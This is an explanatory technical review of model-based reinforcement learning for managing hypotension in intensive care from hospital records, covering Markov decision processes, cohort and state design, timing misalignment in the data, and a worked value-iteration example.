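# Learning treatment policies from hospital records with model-based reinforcement learning: hypotension management and the hazards of deployment

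## Hypotension, hospital records and the terms of reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an algorithm searches for a rule for making a sequence of decisions. The rule should bring the best total result over time, even if that means accepting a worse next step. In medicine, the algorithm usually learns from hospital records, which show what condition thousands of past patients were in, what the staff gave them and what happened afterwards. The model-based form of the method fits a model of how patients respond to treatment, then uses it to compute a policy, which is a rule that gives a treatment for every condition a patient may be in. No patient takes part in the learning, which is the method's attraction but also its main hazard, because the policy's effect on patients is unknown until it is used to treat them.

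Most of this work concerns intensive care, where monitors and charts produce dense records, and much of it concerns sepsis, a severe infection with organ failure. Hypotension, blood pressure too low to supply the organs, is a newer target. Staff can read blood pressure from a monitor, have two main treatments for hypotension, and must reconsider treatment every hour or so.

### Low blood pressure and its treatment

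Intensive care staff usually judge blood pressure by the mean arterial pressure (MAP), the average pressure in the arteries over a heartbeat, and regard a MAP below 65 mmHg as hypotension. Hypotension is very common. Terwindt, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Incidence, Severity and Clinical Factors Associated with Hypotension*, recorded arterial pressure continuously in 499 patients at an Amsterdam hospital, typically for seven or eight hours. MAP fell below 65 mmHg for at least ten seconds in three quarters of the patients, and below 45 mmHg in 9%.

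Organs can hold their blood flow steady across a range of pressures. Under that range flow falls in step with pressure, and the kidneys, heart and gut run short of oxygen. How much harm follows is hard to read off from records. Vincent, Nielsen and colleagues (2018), in *Mean arterial pressure and mortality in patients with distributive shock*, studied 5,347 admissions of patients on vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by narrowing blood vessels. Mortality in intensive care rose by 5.1 percentage points for every extra two hours in a patient's longest spell below 65 mmHg, and by 14.4 points where the threshold was 55. The association survived adjustment for age, severity of illness and laboratory values. But in the same analysis the highest vasopressor dose a patient received predicted death about as strongly as the longest spells of hypotension did, and that hardly proves that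 the drug killed them. Sicker patients have lower pressures and get more of the drug. Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication, and it affects any attempt to learn treatment from records. (The study's authors also included staff of La Jolla Pharmaceutical, a company with a vasopressor to sell.)

Randomised trials do not support the idea that higher blood pressure targets are better. *Higher Versus Lower Mean Arterial Blood Pressure Targets in Vasodilatory Shock* (Long and Gottlieb, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of four trials with 3,873 participants. Higher targets raised 28-day mortality by 3.4 percentage points, or roughly one extra death for every 29 patients, and caused more heart rhythm disturbances. Long and Gottlieb rate the certainty of this evidence as low. One trial supplied nearly two thirds of the participants, the "higher" target varied from usual care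 to 85 mmHg, and the main analysis found no statistically significant difference at 90 days. Even so, the result is a reason to be wary of rewarding an algorithm simply for raising blood pressure.

Intravenous fluid increases the volume of blood returning to the heart, so that the heart pumps more with each beat, if it can. According to *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* (Hiroto, Nishikimi and Shime, 2026), only about half of patients with septic shock (sepsis with circulatory failure) respond in this way. In the others, the fluid does little to raise blood pressure, may collect in the lungs and other tissues, and cannot be removed quickly. Norepinephrine, the usual first vasopressor, constricts arteries and veins and makes the heart contract a little harder. Its harms grow with the dose. In one observational study of 250 patients that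 Hiroto and colleagues cite, a third developed abnormal heart rhythms, and very high doses can cut off blood to fingers and toes. From about 0.3 micrograms per kilogram per minute upwards, each increase also raises blood pressure much less. Vasopressin constricts vessels through a different receptor and so can reduce the norepinephrine needed, but above its usual low dose it too can deprive the gut and skin of blood.

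Guidelines outline treatment but leave many decisions open. The Surviving Sepsis Campaign (2026), an international panel whose recommendations are the common reference for sepsis, recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg with moderate certainty, and suggests 60 to 65 for patients aged 65 or over with low certainty. It suggests at least 30 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours. If circulation is still poor after that, the panel accepts either a liberal or a restrictive approach to further fluid, depending on the patient and the hospital. *The Burden of Sepsis and Septic Shock in the Intensive Care Unit* reports that the CLOVERS and CLASSIC trials found similar 90-day mortality with the two approaches.

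The panel recommends norepinephrine as the first drug and suggests adding vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose keeps rising. Hiroto and colleagues report that clinicians customarily add vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of 0.25 to 0.50 micrograms per kilogram per minute, and they find no established starting dose for norepinephrine. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026) point out in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* that there is also no formal guidance on how fast to reach the target, and that a satisfactory MAP may not mean that the tissues are getting enough oxygen.

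All of that guidance concerns sepsis. Of the hypotensive patients that Terwindt and colleagues followed, 54% were not in shock, and cardiac pump failure was one of the factors most strongly associated with hypotension. A litre of fluid that helps a septic patient may cause pulmonary oedema in a cardiac patient. A policy for hypotension in general therefore has to cover patients outside the scope of the sepsis guidelines.

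### One patient as a Markov decision process

The standard mathematical model for repeated decisions of this kind is the Markov decision process (MDP). In an invented example, a 70-year-old woman with pneumonia has a MAP of 57 mmHg at nine in the morning. Her blood lactate, which rises when tissues lack oxygen, is 3.5 mmol/L. She has passed 20 mL of urine in the last hour and received two litres of fluid overnight, and she is not on a vasopressor.

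These facts, along with her age, diagnosis and whatever else the designer includes, make up her state at hour $t$, written $s_t$. The action $a_t$ is what the staff do next. *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) allows four actions each hour: no treatment, fluids, vasopressors, or both fluids and vasopressors. By ten o'clock the patient is in a new state $s_{t+1}$, which nobody could have predicted exactly, so the MDP contains a transition probability $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ for every state she might reach. Liu, See and colleagues (2020) liken this to a prognosis in *Reinforcement Learning for Clinical Decision Support in Critical Care*, and the comparison is apt if the prognosis is understood to depend on the treatment.

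The "Markov" assumption is that the next state depends only on the present state and action. Whether it holds depends on what the designer includes in the state. A MAP of 57 after two litres of fluid calls for different treatment from a MAP of 57 before any, and if the state omits past fluid, the algorithm cannot distinguish the two patients.

The reward $r_t$ is a number that scores each step. Suppose it is −1 if the patient's MAP is below 65 at the end of the hour and 0 otherwise. The return is the sum of rewards over her course, with later ones scaled down by a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

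$$R = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{T-1} r_{T-1}$$

where $T$ is the number of steps in her course. With $\gamma = 0.9$, two low hours followed by lasting recovery give a return of −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The discount factor looks like a technicality, but with hourly steps it decides how far ahead the algorithm effectively looks. At 0.9, an event 24 hours away carries about 8% of its full weight. At 0.99 it carries 79%. A designer who cares about death on the third day and picks 0.9 has almost removed it from the calculation.

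A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its value in a state, $V^\pi(s)$, is the return to expect on average from that state onwards if the staff follow the policy. The best achievable value, $V^*(s)$, satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\,\big[\, r(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') \,\big]$$

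An action's score is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state $s'$, averaged over the states the action might lead to and weighted by their probabilities. The value of the current state is the score of its best action. Because the unknown $V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, an algorithm typically starts from a guess and updates every state's value repeatedly until the values settle. The score of a single action, the part of the equation after the "max", is written $Q^*(s,a)$.

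Invented numbers for the woman with pneumonia illustrate the equation. Suppose fluid has a 50% chance of restoring her pressure, leading to a state worth −0.5, and a 50% chance of leaving her hypotensive and overloaded with fluid, in a state worth −5. With $\gamma = 0.9$, fluid scores 0.5 × (0 − 0.45) + 0.5 × (−1 − 4.5), or about −3.0. Suppose norepinephrine has a 70% chance of restoring her pressure, leading to a state worth −1.5 because she still has to come off the drug, and otherwise leaves her hypotensive in a state worth −4. It scores about −2.3, so the policy chooses norepinephrine. If her chance of responding to fluid were 70% instead of 50%, fluid would score about −2.0 and the policy would choose it instead. The break-even point is 63%, so an error of 13 percentage points in one transition probability is enough to change the treatment, and nothing in the output would look wrong.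 The reward in this example also ignores abnormal heart rhythms, so any that norepinephrine causes don't affect its score unless they lower her pressure.

### Learning without trying things out

Reinforcement learning became known through games. A program that plays Go can learn by losing a million games against itself, and each loss uses only a little electricity. Learning the same way in intensive care would mean withholding norepinephrine from a patient with a MAP of 50 to see what happens, and an algorithm that started with no knowledge would have to do this to a great many patients. The damage may be permanent, the patient cannot start the hour again, and survival, the outcome that matters, may not be known for weeks.

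Randomised trials do assign treatments by chance, but they compare a few options that doctors already consider defensible, with consent procedures and rules for stopping early. This is very different from letting software try actions because it has no data on them. Developers therefore use offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns only from recorded data. Liu and colleagues' 2020 review describes the algorithm as learning from patient records by trial and error, which is only loosely true because clinicians had already chosen the recorded treatments for their own reasons.

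Those choices form the behaviour policy, the pattern of treatment in the records, which limits what anyone can learn from them. If clinicians almost never leave a MAP of 45 untreated, the records contain almost no evidence about what happens when they do. An algorithm can still estimate the value of withholding treatment. In a game, it would soon try the action and correct the estimate. Offline, it can't try the action, so an estimate that is too high stays in place, and the policy may recommend the action because of that error.

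There are two main ways to learn a policy from records. Model-free methods estimate the action scores $Q^*(s,a)$ directly from recorded steps, without predicting the patient's next state. Model-based methods first fit a transition model, which estimates the transition probabilities, and then find a good policy by solving the Bellman equation or simulating patients in the model. Raghu, Komorowski and Singh (2018) chose a model-based method in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* because it may need less data, though they conceded that the transition model is hard to fit.

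For a hospital, the stronger argument for the model-based approach is probably that people can check a transition model. If it predicts that a patient's MAP will reach 68 an hour after starting norepinephrine, a clinician can compare that with what happened to similar patients. Clinicians can't check a table of action scores this way. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) draw the same contrast in *Medical world models*, their review of learned patient simulators. A team can also change the reward and compute a new policy without refitting the transition model. However, errors accumulate because each simulated hour starts from the predicted end of the previous one, and Raghu and colleagues saw their predictions get worse the further ahead they ran them. Model-based and model-free methods are both subject to confounding by indication, since they learn from the same records.

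### The public databases

Nearly all of this research uses a few American databases, which are open to researchers who complete training in handling patient data and sign a data use agreement. The most widely used, MIMIC-III, covers more than 60,000 intensive care admissions of over 46,000 patients at one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, between 2001 and 2012. It holds charted observations, laboratory results, prescriptions, fluid balance, diagnosis codes and dates of death, including deaths after discharge. Its successor, MIMIC-IV, covers the same hospital from 2008 onwards. The eICU Collaborative Research Database covers about 200,000 admissions in 2014 and 2015 at 208 hospitals across the United States, all of them in a remote-monitoring programme run by Philips. How completely staff charted drug infusions varies between these hospitals, which matters a good deal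 when the infusion is the action a policy chooses.

Infrequent measurement limits what hospital records can show about hypotension. In the MIMIC-III admissions that Vincent and colleagues analysed, MAP readings were 47.5 minutes apart on average, while Terwindt and colleagues counted dips of ten seconds. An hourly record can miss a fall in pressure, the nurse's response and the recovery.

The age of the records is another problem. MIMIC-III shifts all dates to protect privacy, so Vincent and colleagues could tell only whether an admission fell before or after the middle of 2008. Some of the data predates the first Surviving Sepsis Campaign guidelines, published in 2004, and some patients received dopamine, which the campaign now ranks below norepinephrine. MIMIC-IV improves the dating by giving the approximate year of each admission. But the two databases share a hospital and several years,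 so learning a policy on one and testing it on the other is not an independent test. eICU is the better choice for independent testing.

### From sepsis to hypotension

In their 2020 review, Liu and colleagues found 21 studies of reinforcement learning in critical care from 2010 to 2019, 17 of them from the last three years of that period. Sixteen dealt with drug doses. The rest covered when to take patients off a ventilator or make other interventions, which medicines to combine, and what blood glucose to aim for. The glucose study, on 5,565 patients with sepsis, estimated that following its targets would lower 90-day mortality from 31% to 24.7%. This estimate came from simulated courses and learned values, and the approach had not been tried on patients.

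Sepsis received the most attention. Komorowski and colleagues presented a model-based policy with a limited set of patient states in 2016. Raghu and colleagues later used continuous measurements, first with model-free methods and in 2018 with a transition model. The best-known system, the AI Clinician, also dates from 2018. These policies typically set fluid and vasopressor doses in four-hour blocks, which is slow given that blood pressure can collapse in minutes.

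Work on hypotension applied the same drugs and databases to a different problem. Zhang and colleagues took 15,653 stays from MIMIC-III, regardless of the underlying disease, divided the first 72 hours into hourly steps and made recommendations only when MAP was below 65. The OVISS study was narrower, covering only when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Its learned policy added the drug at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 in actual practice. Hiroto and colleagues consider the earlier start physiologically plausible but still investigational. There are still few prospective trials of any learned policy in intensive care.

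## Turning patient records into a decision problem

A hospital record is a series of time-stamped entries, such as a MAP of 57 at 09:00, a norepinephrine infusion from 09:10 and, at 09:40, a lactate result from blood drawn an hour earlier. A Markov decision process requires a regular sequence of states, actions and next states, so researchers must convert the entries into that form before any learning begins. Research papers tend to put the conversion in an appendix, although a mistake in it can spoil the resulting policy.

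### Choosing the patients

The designer first decides whose records to use. *POPCORN* (2020), a model-based study of hypotension, uses 10,142 stays from MIMIC-III, all of adults with at least three low MAP readings in their first 72 hours of intensive care. *Identifying Decision Points for Safe and Interpretable Reinforcement Learning in Hypotension Treatment* (2021) uses 15,653 stays from the same database but defines hypotension as a systolic pressure (the peak of each heartbeat) below 90 mmHg. *Decision-Point Guided Safe Policy Improvement* (2024) requires at least seven MAP readings below 65 mmHg within 72 hours. *Decision-Focused Model-based Reinforcement Learning for Reward Transfer* (2023) has the same requirement and also limits the cohort to patients aged 18 to 80 who stayed at least 24 hours.

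Selecting patients who had seven low readings uses information that nobody at the bedside has at the first low reading. A patient whose pressure recovered after one bag of fluid and stayed up never enters such a cohort, so it over-represents patients in whom early treatment failed. A transition model fitted to it will tend to underestimate the probability that fluid restores blood pressure. In the earlier example of the woman with pneumonia, an error in that probability alone was enough to change the treatment. Qualifying also depends on how often pressure is measured, not only on how sick the patient is. A patient whose nurses chart pressure every 15 minutes can collect seven low readings in an hour and a half, while one with hourly readings needs six hours.

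The 24-hour minimum has a similar effect, because it removes everyone who died on the first day. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, kept only stays of at least eight hours, which they acknowledge may have biased their selection. It is safer to select patients using information that staff would have at the time, such as the first low blood pressure reading, and then follow all of them.

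Hypotension cohorts also usually include only the first 72 hours of a stay. *POPCORN* used this cutoff on the advice of a critical care physician, who said that most acute hypotension appears early and that later care may be quite different. The reason is sensible, but it leaves the policy with no basis for advice about a patient who becomes hypotensive on the fifth day, so software in use needs a rule that stops it from advising after 72 hours.

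### What the state contains and what it lacks

Studies differ widely in how many variables they use to describe a patient's state. The 2023 study with the 24-hour minimum uses four, *POPCORN* nine and the 2024 study eleven. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) uses 29, including summaries of past treatment, and the cohort of 15,653 stays comes with 111, some redundant. A long list makes patients hard to compare, because even ten variables with three levels each give 59,049 possible states, more than the number of patients in MIMIC-III. With too few variables, patients who need different treatment end up in the same state.

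Even the longest list of recorded variables omits things that matter. The simulated hypotension patients in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) have a MAP, a lactate and a urine output, as real patients do, but they also have an index of effective circulating volume and a concentration of vasopressor at its site of action. Hospital records contain neither of these last two, although effective circulating volume largely determines whether fluid will help. Records also omit much of what a doctor notices on entering the room, such as cold, mottled legs or a dressing soaked with blood.

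The Markov assumption therefore fails in practice. Even a state that includes the fluid already given may omit how the patient responded to it, and that response helps predict the effect of the next litre. A designer can test for this by predicting the next MAP from the state alone, then again with the readings and treatments of the previous few hours added. If the predictions improve, the state needs more history.

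The formal remedy is a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the patient's true state $s_t$ is hidden and the hospital records an observation $o_t$ with probability $\Omega(o_t \mid s_t)$. The policy must then act on the whole history of observations and treatments, or on a summary of it. Sun and Tang trained a recurrent neural network, which updates its output at each time step, to compress that history into 128 numbers from which it could predict the next observations. The much smaller *POPCORN* model assumes five hidden states and uses the history to estimate how likely the patient is to be in each.

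Such summaries can recover only what the recorded values imply. Suppose a doctor withheld fluid because a heart scan showed a failing ventricle, and the scan is not in the data. No summary of blood pressures will reliably reveal her reason, and the patient's poor outcome will count against withholding fluid. This is another case of confounding by indication, which a more elaborate state does not remove. *POPCORN* acknowledges that its model assumes no hidden confounding.

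### Gaps and false readings

Monitors produce a pressure every few minutes, but a laboratory may measure lactate only a few times a day, so with hourly steps most lactate values are missing. A common remedy is to repeat the last result until a new one arrives. If the woman with pneumonia had a lactate of 3.5 at nine and 6.0 at three, the filled record stays at 3.5 for five more hours and then jumps to 6.0. A transition model fitted to such data predicts that lactate hardly ever changes, whatever the treatment. Drawing a straight line between the two results is worse for this purpose, although it looks more natural, because the value at noon then depends on the three o'clock result, which was not yet available.

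Missing values are also informative. Doctors order a lactate test when they are worried, so the order itself is evidence about the patient's condition before the result is back. *The Health Gym* (2022), a collection of synthetic data sets for reinforcement learning, draws on a hypotension data set of 3,910 patients that includes variables marking whether staff measured each value in each hour. These markers improve the description of a patient, but they also reflect the habits of one hospital. In a unit that tests everybody every six hours, a lactate test is not a sign of worry, and a policy that relies on the marker will misjudge the patients there. *POPCORN* does not fill in missing values. Its model assigns a probability to each measurement that staff made, and missing measurements contribute nothing to the fit.

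Some recorded values are wrong. In the 2020 study with 29 variables, the researchers looked for individual steps with an outsized effect on their estimate of a policy's performance. One step out of 6,863 had a 29% influence on the estimate. The record showed a plunge in the patient's MAP and no treatment. An intensivist reviewed the surrounding hours, when the patient was alert with stable pressure and normal urine output, and concluded that the reading was an error or a harmless dip. When the researchers replaced it with the last normal value, 80 mmHg, the influence disappeared.

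In another influential step, the patient deteriorated sharply but received fluid only in the following step. The intensivist attributed this apparent delay to a wrong time stamp. If staff record a treatment after giving it, the record can show it an hour late, and the algorithm's data then include a crisis that appears untreated.

### From doses to actions

A pump can run at any rate, but most of these algorithms choose from a short list. The 2021 study has the shortest list, the same four options that Zhang and colleagues use, with no doses. Its researchers left doses out on the grounds that guidelines already cover how much to give. That is doubtful for norepinephrine, since Hiroto and colleagues found no established starting dose. Other designers divide the doses of each treatment into levels. Four levels for each of two treatments give 16 actions, while *POPCORN* uses 20 and Sun and Tang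 use 25.

Sun and Tang add up the fluid given during each step and take the highest vasopressor dose. Both choices discard differences that a nurse would consider important. In a four-hour step, 500 mL given over 15 minutes and a steady 125 mL an hour count as the same action, although the first is a response to falling pressure and the second is routine. A vasopressor dose that lasted five minutes counts the same as one that lasted four hours. The highest vasopressor level, level 4, covers every dose from 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute upward, so someone still has to choose the dose when the policy recommends it. That choice matters because, in this range, the drug's harms grow and its extra effect on pressure shrinks.

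The same vasopressor dose can also reflect opposite decisions. A dose of 0.3 is a large increase for a patient who was on none and a decrease for one who was on 0.6. Unless the state includes the current dose, the algorithm averages the results of escalating treatment with those of reducing it.

Treatments outside the list cause another problem. Many sedatives lower blood pressure, and a nurse may respond to hypotension by reducing the sedative. If sedation is in neither the state nor the actions, the patient's recovery will appear to result from whichever listed action was recorded, including "no treatment".

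### One four-hour window

Researchers must also choose the length of the time step. Ten of the 13 earlier sepsis studies that Sun and Tang list used only four-hour steps, a convention that goes back to the AI Clinician. The usual procedure cuts each stay into windows, averages the measurements in each window to obtain a state and combines the treatments in it to obtain an action. The difficulty is in pairing states with actions.

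Suppose the woman with pneumonia has these MAP readings between eight o'clock and noon:

- 08:00: 72 mmHg
- 09:00: 57 mmHg
- 10:00: 66 mmHg
- 11:00: 73 mmHg

At 09:10, her doctor responds to the reading of 57 by starting norepinephrine at 0.10 micrograms per kilogram per minute. Her blood pressure averages 74 in the four hours before the window, with no vasopressor, 67 during the window, and 75 in the four hours after it, while she is still on the drug.

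| How the designer joins state and action | MAP in the state | Action | MAP in the next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug with the average of its own window | 67 | Norepinephrine | 75 |
| Drug with the average of the previous window | 74 | Norepinephrine | 67 |
| Drug with the last reading before it and the first reading after it | 57 | Norepinephrine | 66 |

Only the last row describes what happened. In the first row, the doctor appears to have started norepinephrine at an adequate pressure of 67, but that average includes the readings of 66 and 73, which the drug had already raised. The recovery caused by the drug is therefore recorded as part of the condition that led the doctor to give it. The average also hides the reading of 57, which was the true reason for the treatment.

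Errors of this kind can lead a policy to recommend too much treatment or too little. Patients who responded quickly to norepinephrine have good window averages and tend to do well. An algorithm may therefore associate the drug with success at a MAP of 67 and recommend it to a patient whose pressure has been steady at 67 all morning and who doesn't need it. Patients whose average stayed at 57 despite the drug are those it failed to help, so the drug looks ineffective at 57, where a newly hypotensive patient most needs it.

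The window's average also can't guide treatment in real time. A doctor may have to decide at 09:05, but the software can't calculate the average until noon, when the action paired with it belongs to the four hours that have just ended.

### How common the misalignment is

Shengpu Tang and colleagues examined this error in *Off by a beat*, published in npj Digital Medicine in 2026. According to Emory University, where Tang works, 80% of the papers they examined on reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment had made it, including an earlier one by Tang. Policies learned from misaligned data recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulations based on clinical data, such a policy left mortality unchanged, while one learned from correctly aligned data reduced it by 8 to 10%. Emory does not specify whether this reduction is relative or in percentage points.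 Because the result comes from simulation, it is better evidence that alignment matters than of how much mortality would fall in a real hospital.

Tang suspects that habits from ordinary prediction caused the error. A program that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis can use a summary of the last four hours, because it forecasts something that comes later, but a treatment policy needs the state from before the decision. If $o_k$ stands for the observations in window $k$ and $u_k$ for the treatment in the same window, the faulty data set consists of steps of the form $(o_k, u_k, o_{k+1})$. The corrected steps are $(o_k, u_{k+1}, o_{k+1})$, which pair each window's observations with the treatment in the next one. The change takes a line or two of code to shift the action index back by one, so that the treatment in window $k+1$ becomes action $k$.

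The shift removes the look-ahead by guaranteeing that no state contains the effect of its own action. But it also makes the fall in blood pressure that prompted the treatment look like a consequence of it. In the second row of the table, which shows the shifted data, the woman has a comfortable MAP of 74, receives norepinephrine and drops to 67. This happens because the next state, $o_{k+1}$, covers the same four hours as the treatment $u_{k+1}$, including the part before the drug started. The shifted data would be right if staff made every decision on the boundary between two windows, but they make decisions when the patient gets worse, which can happen at any point within a window.

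Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, measured how often this occurs in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients who were on continuous insulin. They looked for abnormal glucose readings followed by a matching change in the insulin rate. Even when they joined observations to the next window's treatment, as the correction requires, more than 70% of these pairs of readings and insulin changes came out in the wrong order. Longer windows made the problem worse, but it was already common with one-hour windows.

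A rough calculation shows why. The median time from a high glucose reading to the change in insulin was 14 minutes. Two events that far apart fall into the same one-hour window about 77% of the time and the same four-hour window about 94% of the time. The faster staff respond, the more often the response and its cause share a window, so prompt care makes the data worse. Frost and colleagues did not study vasopressors, but staff who respond to a low MAP within minutes should produce the same pattern, so an hourly hypotension data set is probably vulnerable to it too.

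In the insulin records, averaging also hid episodes of dangerously high and low glucose behind normal means and merged separate dose changes into one.

### What resampling does to a policy

To find out how much harm faulty pairs do without putting patients at risk, Frost and colleagues used a diabetes simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. It simulates ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children. The researchers trained a program to act as a competent but imperfect clinician who could adjust the insulin at irregular intervals, from ten minutes to two hours. They recorded its decisions and prepared several versions of the record. One kept the original timing, another treated every ten-minute step as a new decision, and others averaged the data over two or four hours.

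They then trained three algorithms on each version. One imitated the simulated clinician, and the other two, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning, are established model-free methods for offline learning. They tested the resulting policies on virtual patients who were not in the training data. Both model-free methods performed best with the original timing, where they clearly outperformed the simulated clinician. Every policy learned from four-hour averages did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than policies learned from unprocessed data.

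The researchers also used fitted Q-evaluation, a standard method, to estimate each policy's performance from the prepared records, as a team without a simulator would have to. For policies learned from averaged data, it predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies actually achieved. The policy and the estimate are based on the same distorted records, so the estimate cannot reveal the distortion. Tang's group gives the same warning about misaligned data. A hospital could therefore get a promising retrospective result for a policy that would treat patients worse than its staff do.

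The version with ten-minute decisions failed differently. Its retrospective estimates were fairly accurate, but the algorithms learned policies that relied on correcting the dose every ten minutes. A dose that is reasonable for ten minutes may be dangerous if no one returns for two hours. The equivalent in hypotension would be a policy that picks a norepinephrine dose so high that it is safe only if a nurse soon turns it down.

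It is uncertain how far the losses carry over to blood pressure management. The simulated clinician's intervals were random, whereas real staff return sooner to a patient who is getting worse, and the virtual patients had far fewer measurements than real ones. Frost and colleagues also tested only model-free algorithms, because they considered the published model-based methods hard to compare, each having been built for a single study. The 60% figure is therefore not a reliable estimate of the loss for a model-based policy.

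A transition model fitted to the same inverted pairs would still learn the wrong effect, but its designer has a better chance of noticing. If the model predicts that MAP falls after the staff start norepinephrine, something is wrong. Confounding by indication can produce the same prediction, since sicker patients get the drug and go on deteriorating. Refitting the model with shorter steps is one way to tell the two causes apart, because inverted pairs should become less frequent as the steps shrink, while the difference between sicker and healthier patients will remain.

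### Shorter steps or real decision times

Sun and Tang compared time steps of one, two, four and eight hours on 18,377 sepsis stays from MIMIC-III, with the action index already corrected. They learned policies at each step length and tested each policy on records cut at all four lengths, converting the doses so that the actions matched. They modelled the clinicians' behaviour during learning in two ways. One- and two-hour steps gave the best and most stable results overall with a fixed model based on what clinicians had done for similar patients.

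The advantage is small. The clinicians scored 94.1 on a scale where 100 would mean that every patient survived. On hourly records, the two-hour policy scored 96.3 and the eight-hour policy 93.3, but their confidence intervals overlap widely. On four-hour records, all four policies scored between 94.4 and 94.9. When a neural network was used to model clinicians' behaviour, the eight-hour policy scored highest on hourly records, but the effective sample size (the number of equally weighted patients that would carry as much information) was only 16. All these scores are retrospective estimates from resampled data, and estimates of this kind proved too optimistic in the diabetes simulator.

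Short steps also have drawbacks. They give a policy more chances to depart from what the clinicians did, so fewer recorded stays resemble the course it would have chosen. For the policies learned with the fixed model, the effective sample size was over 300 on eight-hour records and mostly below 50 on hourly ones, from a test set of roughly 2,750 stays. Shortening the step without adjusting the discount factor also changes the goal, because later outcomes get less weight. At a discount factor of 0.99 per step, an outcome 80 hours away keeps 90% of its weight with eight-hour steps and 45% with hourly ones.

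Four-hour steps are hard to defend for hypotension. Hourly steps are better but still lose the order of events within each hour. The alternative is to drop fixed steps and record each decision with its actual time and the last readings before it, as in the third row of the table.

The mathematics for that is a semi-Markov decision process, in which the time between decisions may vary. If $\Delta t_k$ is the time from decision $k$ to the next one and $r_k$ the discounted reward collected in between, the score of a recorded decision becomes

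$$Q(s_k, a_k) = r_k + \gamma^{\Delta t_k}\, V(s_{k+1})$$

so a longer wait means a heavier discount on what follows. A model-based version has to predict both the patient's next state and when the next decision will come. Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, adapted three model-free algorithms in this way. In their test environments with variable timing the adapted algorithms found the best policy and the ordinary versions did not, and the researchers report similar results on records of warfarin dosing. Few others have followed. Of the 50 healthcare studies that Frost and colleagues reviewed, 43 resampled their data to regular intervals, and only one explicitly modelled irregular decision times.

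The semi-Markov approach is hard to apply to intensive care records because they show when a nurse changed an infusion rate, but seldom when she looked at the monitor and chose to leave the pump alone. If the data contain only the changes, the algorithm has no examples of waiting, which is often the right decision. The designer can instead count every new MAP reading as a decision, but some readings were recorded when no clinician was in the room to make one.

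## Fitting a model of patient response and computing a policy from it

Once the records are organized as states, actions and next states, the designer can fit a transition model and compute a policy from it. Computer scientists call computing the policy "planning", and for a small model it is routine arithmetic. The hard part is choosing the type of transition model, which determines how many records the designer needs and how much of the result a clinician can check.

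### Counting and planning with two states

The simplest transition model is a table of counts. Suppose patients can be in only two states, low MAP and normal MAP, and each step lasts an hour. If the records contain 200 hours in which a patient with low MAP received a vasopressor, and MAP was normal at the end of 120 of them, the estimated probability that a vasopressor restores pressure is 0.6. In general,

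$$\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a) = \frac{C(s, a, s')}{C(s, a)}$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the number of times staff took action $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ the number of those times that led to state $s'$.

Let the same counting give 0.3 for the chance that pressure recovers without treatment, and 0.9 for the chance that a normal MAP is still normal an hour later. An hour that starts with normal MAP earns a reward of 1 and an hour that starts with low MAP earns nothing. An hour on the vasopressor costs 0.2, to represent its harms. With a discount factor of 0.9, and a choice of treatment only when MAP is low, the Bellman equations are

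$$V(\text{normal}) = 1 + 0.9\,[\,0.9\,V(\text{normal}) + 0.1\,V(\text{low})\,]$$

$$V(\text{low}) = \max \begin{cases} 0.9\,[\,0.3\,V(\text{normal}) + 0.7\,V(\text{low})\,] & \text{(wait)} \\ -0.2 + 0.9\,[\,0.6\,V(\text{normal}) + 0.4\,V(\text{low})\,] & \text{(vasopressor)} \end{cases}$$

Value iteration is the name for the repeated updating introduced with the Bellman equation. Starting from a value of zero for both states, it gives these results:

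| Sweep | Score of waiting | Score of vasopressor | Value of low MAP | Value of normal MAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 1.81 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 2.50 |
| 4 | 1.24 | 1.47 | 1.47 | 3.10 |
| Settled | 6.63 | 6.88 | 6.88 | 8.52 |

Waiting scores higher in the first sweep because that sweep covers only one hour, and the drug carries an immediate penalty while its benefit comes later. From the second sweep on, the vasopressor scores higher. The values come within 0.01 of their final level after about 65 sweeps. The final score of 6.63 for waiting assumes that staff wait one hour and treat from then on. If they always waited, the score for low MAP would be only 5.87.

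Policy iteration reaches the same answer. It starts with any policy, calculates the value of every state under that policy, switches to a better action wherever there is one, and repeats. Starting from "always wait", the values are 5.87 and 8.04. With those values, the vasopressor scores 6.26, compared with 5.87 for waiting, so the policy switches to it. The values rise to 6.88 and 8.52. Waiting now scores less than treating, so the calculation stops.

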